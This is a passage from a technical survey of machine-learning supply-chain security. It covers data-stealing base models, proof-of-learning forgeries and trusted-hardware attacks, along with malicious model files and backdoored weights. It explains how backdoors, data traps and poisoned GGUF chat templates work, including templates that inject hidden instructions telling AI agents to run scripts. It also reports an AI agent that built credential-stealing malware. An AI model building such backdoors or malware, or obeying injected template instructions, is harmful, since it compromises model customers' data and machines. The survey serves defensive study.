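Rounding destroys the low-order bits because a 4-bit weight can take only 16 values. Suppose these are 0.125 apart. A trained weight of 0.400 might become 0.406 when the attacker overwrites its lowest 18 bits, but both round to 0.375, as does every other number those bits could produce. The rounded file is therefore the same whatever the attacker wrote. Even converting the weights to a 16-bit format removes 13 or 16 of the 18 hidden bits, depending on the format. A customer who keeps the model at full precision can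 get the same protection by filling the low bits with random noise.

This protection fails if the attacker obtains the original checkpoint. It may also fail if the attacker's code does the rounding, since the code could hide data in the choice to round up or down.

The correlation method uses the whole value of each weight, so rounding does less damage. Sixteen evenly spaced values correspond to greys 17 levels apart, which adds an average error of about 4 levels to the existing 30. At 2 bits, the added error would be about 21 levels. A weight keeps its sign unless it rounds to zero, which may happen often because the sign method pushes weights towards zero. Quantization is meant to preserve the model's behaviour, including the synthetic labels, but developers usually check this only on ordinary inputs. If the customer retrains the model to suit the rounding, as Apple did, the retraining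 could weaken all three methods.

### Base models that trap fine-tuning data

The supplier of a base model can steal some of a customer's fine-tuning data, even if the customer fine-tunes the model on its own machines with its own code. *Privacy Backdoors* (Feng and Tramèr, 2024) showed that the supplier can do this by building "data traps" into the model's weights.

A trap is a single unit of the network with output h = max(0, w·x + b). The attacker chooses its weights w and bias b so that very few inputs x make h positive. When a training example does, one step of fine-tuning changes both:

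change in w = −η g x

change in b = −η g

Here η is the step size and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to h. Dividing the change in the weights by the change in the bias gives x, the private example. If x is (0.3, 0.8) and ηg is 10, the weights change by −3 and −8 and the bias by −10, so the ratios are 0.3 and 0.8. The attacker already knows the original weights and bias, and needs only the final ones to calculate the changes.

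Thousands of later training steps could overwrite the captured example, so the trap has to close after one use. The step that captures x also lowers the trap's output on any later input z by ηg(x·z + 1). If inputs are never negative and g is large and positive, the output stays at zero and the trap's weights stop changing. The attacker makes g large by connecting the trap strongly to the network's output. With C possible labels, g is positive with probability 1 − 1/C. Otherwise, the trap stays open and later inputs corrupt the captured example.

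Feng and Tramèr built traps into BERT, an early language model from Google, in groups that capture whole sentences. After fine-tuning on 5,452 questions, one such model yielded 16 reconstructions, about 15 of them readable, including "what must a las vegas blackjack dealer do when he reaches 16?" The reconstructions cover less than 0.3 per cent of the data, but they reproduce those questions almost word for word.

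The attacker needs the fine-tuned weights, although Feng and Tramèr also recovered a picture from a small network using only the model's answers, in under 10,000 queries. To recover data from the weights, the attacker also needs the customer to update the whole model with plain gradient steps. Adam, the more usual algorithm, scales the step for each weight separately, so the simple division would no longer work. The traps can also be conspicuous because they reduce accuracy. An image model that normally reached 95.0 per cent accuracy reached only 82.6 per cent with traps, though Feng and Tramèr suggest that an attacker could compensate by tampering with a larger model.

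Another paper with the same main title, *Privacy Backdoors* (2024) by Wen and colleagues, describes base models that make it easier to tell whether a particular record was in the fine-tuning data. This reveals less, but it can be serious if the data came from, say, the patients of one clinic.

### Base models that repeat fine-tuning data on request

Language models can leak far more, including the customer's private training questions. In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained base models to respond to a special instruction by repeating, word for word, a user's question from the training data that begins with a given word, or refusing if there was none. After the customer fine-tunes such a model on private questions and answers, the same instruction makes it repeat the customer's questions.

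An attacker who knew nothing about the private data recovered up to 76.3 per cent of 5,000 questions exactly, using only the model's answers. Knowing every opening word and how often each occurred raised this to 94.9 per cent for a model with 32 billion parameters. In one comparison with a smaller model, the attack recovered 39.6 per cent, while the same instruction recovered 9.1 per cent from an ordinary base model, so some fine-tuning data leaks even without tampering. The backdoored models did as well as the originals on general tests. A customer could look for the backdoor by asking the model for training questions in the customer's own words, but this revealed nothing when the attacker's instruction was a nonsense phrase.

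The attack still worked when the customer trained only an adapter or rounded the finished weights to 8 bits. Zhang and colleagues did not try the 4 or 2 bits common on phones. More fine-tuning made the leak worse. The attack does depend on whether the customer trains the model to predict the users' questions as well as the answers, which a popular fine-tuning library did by default. When the customer trained on the answers alone, the average share of a question that the model reproduced correctly fell from 29.8 to 5.2 per cent.

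Research in 2026 relaxed other conditions. The method of Zhang and colleagues works on ordinary sentences, but when Li and colleagues tested it on random strings, such as passwords and access keys, it recovered none. Li and colleagues' own attack used the code that accompanies many base models and runs when the customer loads one. Nearly half of the 60 most popular text-generation models on Hugging Face required such code.

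The attacker's malicious code searches the training text for patterns typical of secrets, then adds hidden training steps that teach the model to output each secret in response to a numbered query. Each response includes a check code, which lets the attacker tell real secrets from invented ones. The customer's machine needs no network connection. The researchers tested the attack on three tasks, using secrets they had planted. The attacker recovered over 98 per cent of the secrets exactly, and the model's scores on its intended task fell by at most 3 per cent. Recovery fell to 67 per cent when the researchers nearly doubled the share of secret text.

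Even with a trustworthy base model, training data can leak if strangers contribute to it. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) studies an attacker who submits examples to a shared dataset. For each question, the attacker adds a second example that requests a question on the same topic and gives the original question as the answer. With fifty such examples, about 1 per cent of the data, the attacker could recover 8.8 per cent of other people's questions almost word for word, up from 2.4 per cent. Filters missed most of the poisoned examples.

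### What limits the leaks

Disconnecting the training machine from the network stops supplied code from sending the data out directly, but the machine's operator can still copy the data, and the data can still leak through the model's weights.

Code that hides data is hard to catch in review because its malicious parts resemble ordinary techniques. Many honest programs also add terms to the loss or synthetic examples to the training data. Four standard code scanners did not flag the code that Li and colleagues wrote, and 30 reviews by two AI models also missed its purpose. The attack made training only 13.8 per cent slower. A safer policy is to refuse code that comes with a downloaded model, though this rules out some popular models. Wen and colleagues recommend that publishers release checksums so that customers can recognise a tampered copy of a well-known model.

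Differential privacy limits how much any single record can influence the model. Let M(D) be the model that a randomised training procedure produces from the dataset D, and let D′ be the same dataset with one record added or removed. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

DP-SGD, the usual method for training with differential privacy, caps the length of each example's gradient and adds random noise to every step. The strength of the guarantee is measured by ε, with smaller values protecting better. Leaving aside δ, which is tiny, one record can make an outcome at most 2.7 times as likely when ε is 1, but almost 3,000 times as likely when ε is 8.

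Developers have often accepted large values of ε, assuming that real attackers learn much less than the guarantee allows. Feng and Tramèr found that this assumption is unsafe when the base model has been tampered with. For a guaranteed ε of 8, they estimated that an attacker who could only query the model achieved a leak equivalent to an ε of about 5.8.

Differential privacy also reduces the model's performance. In a test by Zhang and colleagues, an ε of 4 cut the average matching share of extracted questions from 50.9 to 0.9 per cent, but accuracy on mathematics problems dropped from 14.0 to 1.2 per cent. Even an ε of 100 stopped most of the leak, but accuracy was only 4.6 per cent. Li and colleagues blocked their own attack completely with an ε of 4, but lost more than half of the benefit of fine-tuning. They add that malicious code could switch the protection off, so differential privacy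 requires trusted code. The guarantee is also probabilistic and does not rule out every leak. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) shows a social security number extracted from a model despite DP-SGD.

An attacker needs access to a model to recover the data hidden in it. A bank that runs a model only for its own staff therefore has some protection, but a company that puts one in a phone app has very little, because the attacker can install the app. The owner of a server can at least block a user who submits 170,000 meaningless images, whereas nobody counts the queries on a phone. The realistic version of the attack by Zhang and colleagues takes up to 600,000 replies. At 20 tokens each, a phone that generates 27 tokens a second would produce them in about five days. An attacker who copies the model off the phone can use faster machines and can also read whatever the weights contain.

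## Proving that the training was done as agreed

Many of the attacks described so far require the trainer to depart from what the customer ordered, for example by adding poisoned examples or changing the loss. A customer could catch this by repeating the training, but a customer with enough machines to do so would not have outsourced the work. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives this lack of resources as the reason customers need other evidence. Checking that evidence must take the customer far less computation than training, and producing it must not slow the trainer down so much that no trainer would agree to it.

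The agreement has to be exact before anyone can check it. It fixes the starting weights, the data and their order, the training code and its settings. One training step is then

(wᵢ₊₁, sᵢ₊₁) = f(wᵢ, sᵢ, dᵢ)

where w stands for the weights, s for the optimizer's running averages, d for the batch of data and f for the agreed update program. The trainer has kept the agreement if it began with the agreed weights and this equation holds at every step.

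### Logs with spot checks

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposes that the trainer keep a log while training as usual. The log contains the weights saved at regular intervals, a list of the examples used in between, and signatures of the data. A checker starts from one saved set of weights and repeats the training steps up to the next. The log passes if the distance between the recomputed weights and the logged ones is less than a tolerance δ.

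The checker needs this tolerance because two honest runs of the same step rarely give identical results on GPUs, the processors that do most training. The tolerance has to be larger than these accidental differences but much smaller than the distance between two separately trained models. To save work, the checker can replay only the largest updates in each pass through the data, on the theory that large updates occur mainly in forged logs.

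*"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) describes a way to forge a log with less computation than training takes. Jia and colleagues had argued that forgery would take at least as much, because the forger would have to run gradient descent backwards from the finished weights. The forger instead places invented checkpoints along a straight line from some starting weights to the finished ones, closer together than δ, and alters the training examples so that they barely move the weights. A checker who replays a section therefore ends with nearly the same weights as at the start, within δ of the next checkpoint, and accepts the section.

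Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) found in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that this attack works only when the checker is lax. In one experiment, the attackers had assumed checkpoints 100 steps apart and a tolerance of a tenth of the distance between two separate training runs, so eleven evenly spaced jumps would cover the whole distance. When Fang and colleagues made both the interval and the tolerance ten times smaller, the attack failed.

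Fang and colleagues, several of whom helped invent Proof-of-Learning, then built attacks that work at any setting, need a fraction of the computation and do not require the training data. One weakness they identified is the rule for choosing which updates to replay. If the checker always replays the largest ones, a forger can make those genuine and falsify the rest. They concluded that nobody can make Proof-of-Learning provably secure without a better theory of how random noise affects training.

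A dishonest contractor could use such a forgery to hide a backdoor. It would train the backdoored model however it liked, then produce a log that makes the model's weights appear to come from the agreed process.

An honest trainer's logs are also very large. Replaying a step of Adam requires the weights and both running averages, which take 36 GB for a model with 3 billion parameters. A run over 10 trillion tokens in batches of 4 million has 2.5 million steps, and saving this state at every hundredth step takes 900 TB.

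### How many false steps escape

Suppose a checker can replay any training step perfectly and replays each one independently with probability p, and the trainer cannot predict which steps will be replayed. A single false step escapes detection with probability 1 − p, and k false steps all escape with probability (1 − p)ᵏ.

| False steps | Chance that all escape if the checker replays 1% | Share to replay for a 95% chance of catching at least one |
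|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% |
| 10 | 90% | 26% |
| 100 | 37% | 3% |
| 300 | 5% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.3% |

Spot checks thus work well against a trainer who cheats throughout the run, such as one who skips a tenth of the work to save money, but a backdoor may need far fewer false steps. The data-ordering attack described earlier used 80 batches. Even if the agreement had fixed the order of the data, a checker who replayed 1 per cent of the steps would have had a 45 per cent chance of missing all 80.

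Tampering is hardest to detect when it is confined to a single step. A trainer could follow the agreement in all but one of 2.5 million steps, and in that one replace the weights with those of a backdoored model prepared elsewhere. A checker who wants a 95 per cent chance of finding that step must replay 95 per cent of the run, which takes almost as much computation as the training did. The checker can improve its odds by always replaying the last steps and any that change the weights by an unusually large amount. The trainer can respond by making the swap earlier, and by preparing the backdoored model from a checkpoint from the agreed training so that the weights change only slightly.

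### Spot checks during the run

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) moved the checking into the training run. Before each step, a program on the trainer's machines records a fingerprint of the weights, the running averages and the batch. After the step, it records a fingerprint of the new weights and averages, then draws a random number to decide whether to replay the step. The draw depends on the fingerprints and on a secret key that changes after each use, so the trainer cannot know in advance which steps are safe to falsify, or repeat the draw until it gets the result it wants. The program signs each record together with a hash of the previous one, so removing or altering a record later would break the chain.

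The customer checks this chain and confirms that the delivered model matches a fingerprint in it. One ordinary processor core can do this, because the trainer's machines have already done the computationally heavy replays. Replaying a step immediately, with the same compiled program, also avoids many of the hardware differences that Proof-of-Learning had to tolerate.

The fingerprint replaces the 900 terabytes of saved weights. The program multiplies each weight matrix by a set of fixed random directions and keeps only a hash of the result. The trainer knows these directions and could look for a change that has no effect along any of them, but with l directions, such a change must alter at least l + 1 weights in the same row. During a replay, the program compares the fingerprints, all the running averages and one randomly chosen weight.

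With 1 per cent of steps replayed, a model with 2.02 billion parameters took at most 1.19 times as long to train and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. These figures come from training on two GPUs, and the program does much of its copying while the GPUs wait for each other's data. When Liu and Sharma added, removed or substituted training text, they detected the change almost exactly as often as the theory predicts.

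The formal guarantee is much weaker against a trainer who makes a change that the fingerprint doesn't detect. A replay compares only one weight, so if the change affects 1,000 of 2 billion weights, the replay has a 1 in 2 million chance of comparing an altered one. Liu and Sharma tried to exploit this by optimising altered versions of a 100-million-parameter model to match its fingerprint. The fingerprint still differed detectably in every version they report, so the attack is harder than the guarantee alone implies, though other attackers may find better methods.

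The larger assumption is that the recording program stays secure on a machine that the trainer controls. The program contains the signing keys, so a trainer who extracted them could sign any history. Liu and Sharma obfuscated the program to make it hard to read or modify, and they describe its security as an engineering assumption. This calls for caution because cryptographers broke the best-known early design for hiding keys this way within about two years. The program also shares a Python interpreter with the trainer's code, and Liu and Sharma call their protection against interference "best-effort". They suggest producing a cryptographic proof that the recording program ran correctly, which would remove the need for obfuscation but take longer.

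### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a checker verify that a computation was correct without seeing the private numbers in it, so the customer does not have to trust the trainer, the chips or an obfuscated program.

Checking a calculation can take far fewer operations than repeating it. Suppose a trainer claims that C is the product of two matrices A and B, each with 4,096 rows and columns. Repeating the multiplication takes about 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations. The checker can instead choose a random column of numbers r and compare Cr with A(Br), which takes about 10⁸ operations. If C is wrong, the two results almost certainly differ.

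Proofs of training use a related method called sumcheck, which does not require the checker to see the matrices. The trainer first publishes commitments, short fingerprints that fix every entry in the matrices, and then answers a series of random questions about sums of those entries. For functions that are not built from sums and products, the trainer proves that each pair of input and output appears in a public table. The arithmetic uses whole numbers, so the trainer must convert the weights and intermediate results from floating point. The trainer must also commit to all the intermediate results, which take far more space than the model.

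In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) generated proofs of individual fine-tuning steps for six open language models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. They used LoRA, which trains only a small adapter. On a GPU with 80 GB of memory, proving a step on one training example took 122 seconds for the smallest model and 249 seconds for the slowest. The commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. Checking a proof took less than 4 seconds.

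*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) measured the same system again with inputs of different lengths. For a 13-billion-parameter model and a 2,048-token example, one step took 327 seconds to prove and 47 seconds to check. As of November 2026, that was the largest model for which anyone had proved a training step. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports proving times of 17 to 31 seconds per step, but Xia and colleagues list the size of that paper's model as not reported.

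For a 7-billion-parameter model, Xia and colleagues found that proving a training step took 5,000 times as long as running it with 64 tokens, and 11,100 times as long with 2,048. At the longer length, fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, one at a time, would take about four minutes without proofs and 29 days with them. The trainer could prove different steps on different GPUs but would still have to pay for all the processor time.

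Training all the weights is harder to prove than training an adapter. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system called Kaizen that takes about 15 minutes to prove each training step for VGG-11, an old image classifier. Even if proving full language-model training took only 10,000 times as much computation as the training itself, a ten-day run on a thousand processors would take those same processors about 270 years to prove.

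Liang and colleagues therefore prove only the model's test score, which is easier. The trainer commits to the finished weights, the customer then chooses test examples, and the trainer proves the model's score on them. The computation needed for the proof does not depend on how long the training took. For a 13-billion-parameter model and 512 tokens, the main operations took 131 seconds to prove and less than half a second to check. This helps a customer who never receives the weights, since the trainer cannot swap in a better model for the test. But a backdoored model also passes an ordinary accuracy test, so the proof does not rule out a backdoor.

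Proof software can itself be faulty. Xia and colleagues found that a reworked version of a published system for proving language-model inference did not tie the proof to the values of the weights, so a model with altered weights still passed. The "zero knowledge" property protects the trainer's secrets from the customer, but it does not hide the customer's data from the trainer, who needs that data to compute the proof.

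### Repeating the work at a second provider

A customer can also pay two providers for the same training and compare the results. This doubles the bill, adding far more than the 19 per cent that Liu and Sharma report but far less than a zero-knowledge proof would. The comparison works as long as at least one provider is honest.

If the two providers' results differ, the customer can find out who cheated without repeating the whole run. Both providers give it hashes of their weights from many points in the run. The customer first compares the hashes from the middle. If they match, the providers diverged later, and otherwise earlier. By repeatedly halving the interval, the customer can find the first step on which they disagree, which takes about 22 comparisons for 2.5 million steps. It can then narrow the dispute to one operation within that step and repeat only that operation. Verde, one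 of the systems that Xia and colleagues review, settles disputes this way. This method easily finds a single decisive false step, which a spot check would probably miss.

The method requires honest providers to get identical results, but they usually do not. Different chips add numbers in different orders and round them differently, and these small differences grow over thousands of steps. Changing even one bit completely changes a hash, so two honest providers' hashes would differ almost at once. The customer could allow some tolerance, but a dishonest provider could then hide its cheating within it, which is the weakness Fang and colleagues exploited.

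Researchers have tried to make repeated training runs give identical results. Verde provides versions of common operations that add numbers in the same order on every chip. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh had the trainer compute at higher precision than necessary, round the results and record how it rounded the doubtful cases, so that the second run could do the same. Both methods slow training somewhat, and the providers must use compatible software.

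Two providers may not be independent, because they can rent machines from the same cloud company, use the same library or belong to the same owner. Sending data to a second company also gives its employees the chance to copy it. For medical records or private messages, that could be a worse risk than the one the customer wanted to remove.

### Trusted hardware in the cloud

A trusted execution environment protects code and data by keeping them in an encrypted area of memory. Before sending any data, the customer requests an attestation, which is a statement signed with a key in the chip and containing a hash of the code loaded into the protected area. The customer checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates and the hash against the agreed code. If both match, the customer sends the key that decrypts its data. Nvidia has offered this on its data-centre GPUs since the H100, which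 works with a protected area on an Intel or AMD processor.

This is the only one of the four approaches that also hides the training data from the provider. It requires no replay and can cover every step of the run, but the customer has to trust the chip makers and trust that their keys stay secret.

Peng and colleagues rate the overhead of this approach as low, but the overhead depends on how much data leaves the protected chips. In 2024 benchmarks of language-model inference on the H100, protection slowed most queries by less than 7 per cent, because the GPU computes at full speed and only its traffic with the rest of the machine needs encryption. Training on several GPUs involves far more traffic, because they exchange gradients at every step. In 2025 tests with four protected GPUs, a training step took eight times as long on average and more than 40 times as long in the worst case. Nvidia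 says that its newer Blackwell chips encrypt the links between GPUs with almost no loss of speed.

Another way to reduce the overhead is to use protected hardware only for spot checks. Xia and colleagues describe a system in which ordinary GPUs do the fine-tuning and record commitments to intermediate results, and protected hardware later repeats a random sample of the work. This made training 11 to 36 per cent slower. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the system stored 179 to 304 GB for every 2,048 examples. Because the protected hardware repeats only a sample of the work, it would probably miss a single false step.

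In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on attestations. They built a device for less than 1,000 dollars that fits between a server's memory module and its socket and records all the data that passes through. The data is encrypted, but the same value at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. The researchers recovered the secret signing key by watching for repeated values while an Intel processor signed an attestation. Anyone with such a key can forge attestations for an unprotected machine. The researchers also used the stolen keys to defeat Nvidia's protection, which relies on the processor beside the GPU. Two other attacks published that autumn, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked on an older type of memory, and the Battering RAM device cost about 50 dollars.

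AMD replied that it did not plan a fix because its product's threat model excludes physical attacks, as do Intel's and Nvidia's. This exclusion is reasonable if the customer fears network intruders, or a cloud employee who can log in to the servers but not open them. But it leaves the customer unprotected against a dishonest provider, which owns the building and can install the device undisturbed. Ordinary attestations do not reveal where a machine is, so one leaked key can make a server in an unguarded warehouse look like one in a well-run data centre.

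### Faithful training on bad data or code

All four approaches check only that the trainer carried out the agreed computation. If the agreed data or code introduce a backdoor, a trainer who follows the agreement will produce a backdoored model and valid evidence that the training was done as agreed.

Checks that training was done as agreed do not detect poison in the agreed data. Suppose one of the customer's suppliers has put 250 poisoned documents into the training text, as in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. Replaying any step reproduces the logged weights, because the documents are part of the agreed data. A second provider that repeats the training produces the same backdoor, so the two models match. A zero-knowledge proof correctly shows that the weights follow from those documents, and an attestation that the agreed program processed them.

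The same applies to the code. If the customer approves a training program that uses a library altered as in the attack by Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, the malicious loss calculation becomes part of f. Liu and Sharma measure the size of the update program to stop a trainer from hiding large amounts of data in it, but a few extra lines would barely change its size. Their system also guarantees nothing about the starting weights, because they wanted it to work for fine-tuning, so a trainer can fine-tune a backdoored base model and still comply fully with the agreement.

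Xia and colleagues point to a similar problem with proofs of inference. In an attack called Hollow-LLM, a provider keeps the agreed architecture but chooses weights that reduce the calculation to that of a much smaller model. The proof is valid because the provider ran the committed weights, but the customer does not get the large model it expected.

Good records can still help after someone finds a backdoor. The chain that Liu and Sharma's program produces includes hashes of every short passage of training text, so a customer who learns of a poisoned document can check whether the trainer used it. The customer still has to inspect the data, code and starting weights by other means before training.

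## Downloaded models: what can hide in the file and in the weights

Customers who fine-tune a model usually download the starting weights from a model hub, and the download can harm them in two ways. A malicious file runs hostile code on the customer's computer when someone opens it. A file of backdoored weights contains only numbers and opens without harming the computer, but the model misbehaves when an input contains the attacker's trigger.

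Malicious code in a model file and a backdoor in the model's weights are both often called "malicious models", but they need different defences. A malware scanner checks the file for things that do not belong there, such as a known virus or an instruction to start another program. Backdoored weights contain only plausible numbers. A weight might be 0.034 where a clean network has 0.031, and the backdoor is the combined effect of many such differences, so a scanner could examine every byte without finding it. An accuracy test can miss malicious code in the file, because a model can score perfectly while its file installs a virus.

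### Why opening a model can run code

Pickle, Python's standard format for saving objects, can store almost anything a program holds in memory. To make this possible, a pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, which can include calls to named functions. A model file normally uses these calls to create tables of weights, but a malicious file can use them to run commands on the machine while the file is loading, before anyone uses the model.

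Smith and Ingram report that researchers discovered more than 100 malicious models of this type on Hugging Face in early 2024 and were still finding others a year later. Keras, another deep learning library, had a similar weakness because it lets developers put their own small functions into a network and saves them as executable code. Later versions have a safe mode that blocks such code, but an attacker could get around it by supplying a file in an older format, which Keras still opened with its old, vulnerable code.

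Newer versions of PyTorch accept only harmless pickle instructions by default. Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, is a more thorough solution because it has no instructions. The file begins with a list of the name, shape and position of each tensor (a block of weights), followed by the weights as plain numbers.

However, a model downloaded from a hub is a folder that contains more than the weights. Models with an unusual design often need code that the standard libraries lack, so their folders include Python files and a configuration file that points to them. The libraries are supposed to run this code only if the user allows it through the trust_remote_code setting. Anyone who does so is running a stranger's program, and storing the weights as safetensors gives no protection against it.

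ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises an attack of this kind that the security company JFrog described on 24 November 2026. A new account had published what looked like a small Llama model, but the files contained a program that collected passwords and access keys. The program could start through custom loading code or pickle files. Fourteen seconds after the upload, it ran on the machine that had made it and published that machine's secrets. The secrets showed that an AI agent called ARTEX, running on GPT-5.4, had built the model. JFrog could not identify the person directing the agent.

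Five hours later the same account published a model with no weights, only the malicious code. Hugging Face showed no warning, because a scanner for pickle files had nothing to examine. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no real victims. The program sent the data it stole to a repository on Hugging Face, so a company that lets its servers use the site might not have noticed. ThreatRoundup advises companies to let such servers download from Hugging Face but not upload to it.

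Refusing custom code protects the customer only if the library enforces the refusal. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, reports on flaws in Diffusers, a library for image-generating models with about 7 million downloads a month. The library checked for custom code in one step and loaded the model in another, so an attacker who made the two steps read different things could run code without permission. One version of the attack required changing the repository in the roughly 0.3 seconds between two requests, but others needed no such timing.

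The security company Zafran reported the first of these flaws to Hugging Face in March 2026. Hugging Face fixed the flaws on 1 May by moving the check to the step that loads the code, but customers with older versions remained exposed. Zafran published its research on 27 July. It also found a similar flaw in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for language models and many other kinds of model.

### Chat templates and unused space

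People who run language models on their own computers often download them as GGUF files, the format that llama.cpp and similar programs read. A GGUF file contains a description of the model, a table with the position of each tensor, and the weights. Unlike pickle, the format has no instruction that can call any function, but an attacker can still misuse two parts of the file.

A GGUF file can include a chat template, a small program that runs before every reply. It combines the user's messages, the earlier replies and any standing instructions into the single text that the language model reads. The programs that run GGUF models generally prevent the template from reaching the operating system, but it controls what the model reads and can add instructions that the user never sees. Models in other formats have the same kind of template in a separate file.

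An attacker can also append a whole piece of malware after the last tensor. This doesn't affect the model, because programs read only the parts of the file that the table lists. The safetensors loader rejects such a file, because the listed tensors must fill it exactly. As EvilModel demonstrated in 2021, an attacker can still hide malware in the low-order bits of the weights, where Song and colleagues hid training data. In either place, the malware does nothing until another program extracts it.

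Attackers have now used both parts of the GGUF file together. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, which found five malicious models. All five were in GGUF format, and together they had 2,428 downloads. The security project Malspark published the results on 27 November 2026, a day after the scan.

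An account called Mir2k had uploaded two of the five and attached a Windows remote-control program to the end of each file. The chat templates were harmless until 26 November, when the account replaced them with templates that told the model to begin every reply with a command. If a user ran the command on Windows, it would extract and start the hidden program. Anyone who had inspected the template a few days earlier would have found nothing wrong, so customers should keep using the exact version they examined and inspect any update before adopting it.

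The other three models, from an account called timdedid, targeted AI agents with permission to run commands. When a user's message contained the words "What is", the template added a false system instruction to download and run a script. This is a backdoor with a trigger, but it is in the template rather than the weights.

Antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alert about the five models, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). Mir2k had compressed one copy of the malware, which removed the byte patterns that antivirus programs search for, and a chat template is ordinary text. A scanner can easily detect both tricks by comparing the file's length with the table of tensors and reading the template. Düzgün released a free tool that runs both checks and can rebuild a clean file with the same weights.

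Faisal (2026) reports in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that Hugging Face disabled all five repositories, but that downloads had reached 2,807 by 28 November. One copy was still available from Ollama, another popular source of models.

Five in 3.27 million is a very low rate, about one in 650,000, but it covers only attacks that the scan could recognise. The count excludes the repositories that JFrog found two days earlier, because Hugging Face had already disabled them, and the scan would not have detected backdoored weights. The number of downloads probably overstates the number of victims, because one person can download a model several times and the malware ran only if somebody used the command or gave an agent permission to run it.

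| Hiding place | When it causes harm | Does safetensors remove it? | Can a file scanner find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle instructions | When the file loads | Yes | Usually |
| Custom loading code | When the model loads, normally with the user's permission | No, the code is in a separate file | Sometimes, though malicious code can resemble ordinary code |
| Chat template | During a conversation | No, the template is in a separate file | Yes, if it reads templates |
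| Space after the last tensor | When something extracts the contents | Yes | Yes, if it checks the file's length |
| Backdoored weights | When the trigger appears | No | No |

### Backdoors that survive fine-tuning

Gu and colleagues used their traffic-sign network to test whether fine-tuning erases a backdoor in downloaded weights. They simulated an attacker who trains a backdoored network on US signs and uploads it, and a customer who downloads it and retrains it on clean photographs of Swedish signs.

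The customer in this experiment kept the early layers of the network, which detect features such as edges and patches of colour, and retrained the last three layers from scratch. This was common practice because it avoids most of the training, but it also kept the part of the network that recognised the trigger. In the last of the early layers, Gu and colleagues had found three groups of units that became active only when the sticker was present, and these still responded to it in the Swedish network. The new layers were trained on images without stickers, so they had not learned to ignore the signal. The attacker could still cause errors, but could no longer choose which wrong answer the network gave, because the Swedish signs fell into different classes.

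Gu and colleagues then strengthened the backdoor before the upload by multiplying the weights into those units. The table gives the accuracy of the resulting Swedish networks.

| Starting network | Clean images | Images with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Backdoored, strengthened 20 times | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| Backdoored, strengthened 100 times | 59.4% | 30.8% |

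The honest network lost 2.5 points when the sticker was present, perhaps because the sticker covers part of the sign, while the ordinary backdoored network lost 13.3. But the backdoored network scored 2.2 points higher on clean images, so a customer who compared the two on a normal test would have chosen it.

Gu and colleagues state that the strengthened backdoor reduced accuracy by 25 per cent, but they do not specify the comparison. The figure matches the gap between the honest network and the network strengthened 20-fold when both were tested on images with the trigger (70.2 − 45.1 = 25.1 points). The strengthened network's own accuracy fell by 23.2 points from clean to triggered images. The comparison with the honest network is more informative because it leaves out the errors that a sticker causes in any network.

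Strengthening the backdoor made it easier to notice, because the network's accuracy on clean images fell to 68.3 per cent. That was 4.4 points below the honest network, a slightly larger drop than the 3 per cent that Gu and colleagues mention. But a customer with no honest network for comparison would have little reason to find that accuracy suspicious.

Even the clean network misclassified more than a quarter of the Swedish signs, so the experiment is better evidence that a trigger detector can survive fine-tuning than of how much damage it would do in a good system. Retraining every layer might also weaken the backdoor, as further training on clean data did in one experiment by Souly and colleagues. Thorough testing of the downloaded model can miss a problem, because some models become harmful only after quantization. Researchers have built tools that check a model's weights and behaviour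 for backdoors, but this is much harder than scanning a file.

### What hubs check

In 2017 Gu and colleagues also looked at how people obtained models for fine-tuning. The most popular source was the Caffe Model Zoo, a list of 39 models for the Caffe deep learning library. Each entry led to a short description with a link to the weights on another server and usually a hash of the file. Caffe's download program checked the hash, but people who downloaded the weights by hand might not.

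The researchers found 22 descriptions with no hash. For a model called Network in Network, the published hash did not match the file. The model had 49 stars and 24 comments, none of which mentioned the mismatch. Gu and colleagues suspected that its author had updated the weights and forgotten to update the hash, but users apparently would not have noticed an attacker's replacement any sooner. Because the list was a wiki, an attacker could also have edited it and supplied a matching hash for a backdoored model. Conversion programs made Caffe models usable in other libraries, including Apple's Core ML, so a bad model could have reached phone apps whose developers had never used Caffe.

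Hugging Face runs an antivirus program on uploaded files, lists the functions that each pickle file would call, and searches for passwords uploaded by mistake. It also shows results from outside scanners, including JFrog's. According to the security company HiddenLayer, Hugging Face sent files from repositories connected with a July 2026 break-in to VirusTotal, which compares results from many antivirus programs. A warning normally appears as a label beside the file, and the customer decides whether to act on it. None of these scans tests whether the weights contain a backdoor.

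A repository's popularity is a poor substitute for a malware scan. In May 2026 HiddenLayer found a repository that imitated OpenAI and contained password-stealing malware. It had 667 likes and 244,000 downloads. Claw Times reports that most of the accounts behind the likes appeared to be automatically generated and the download count may also have been inflated.

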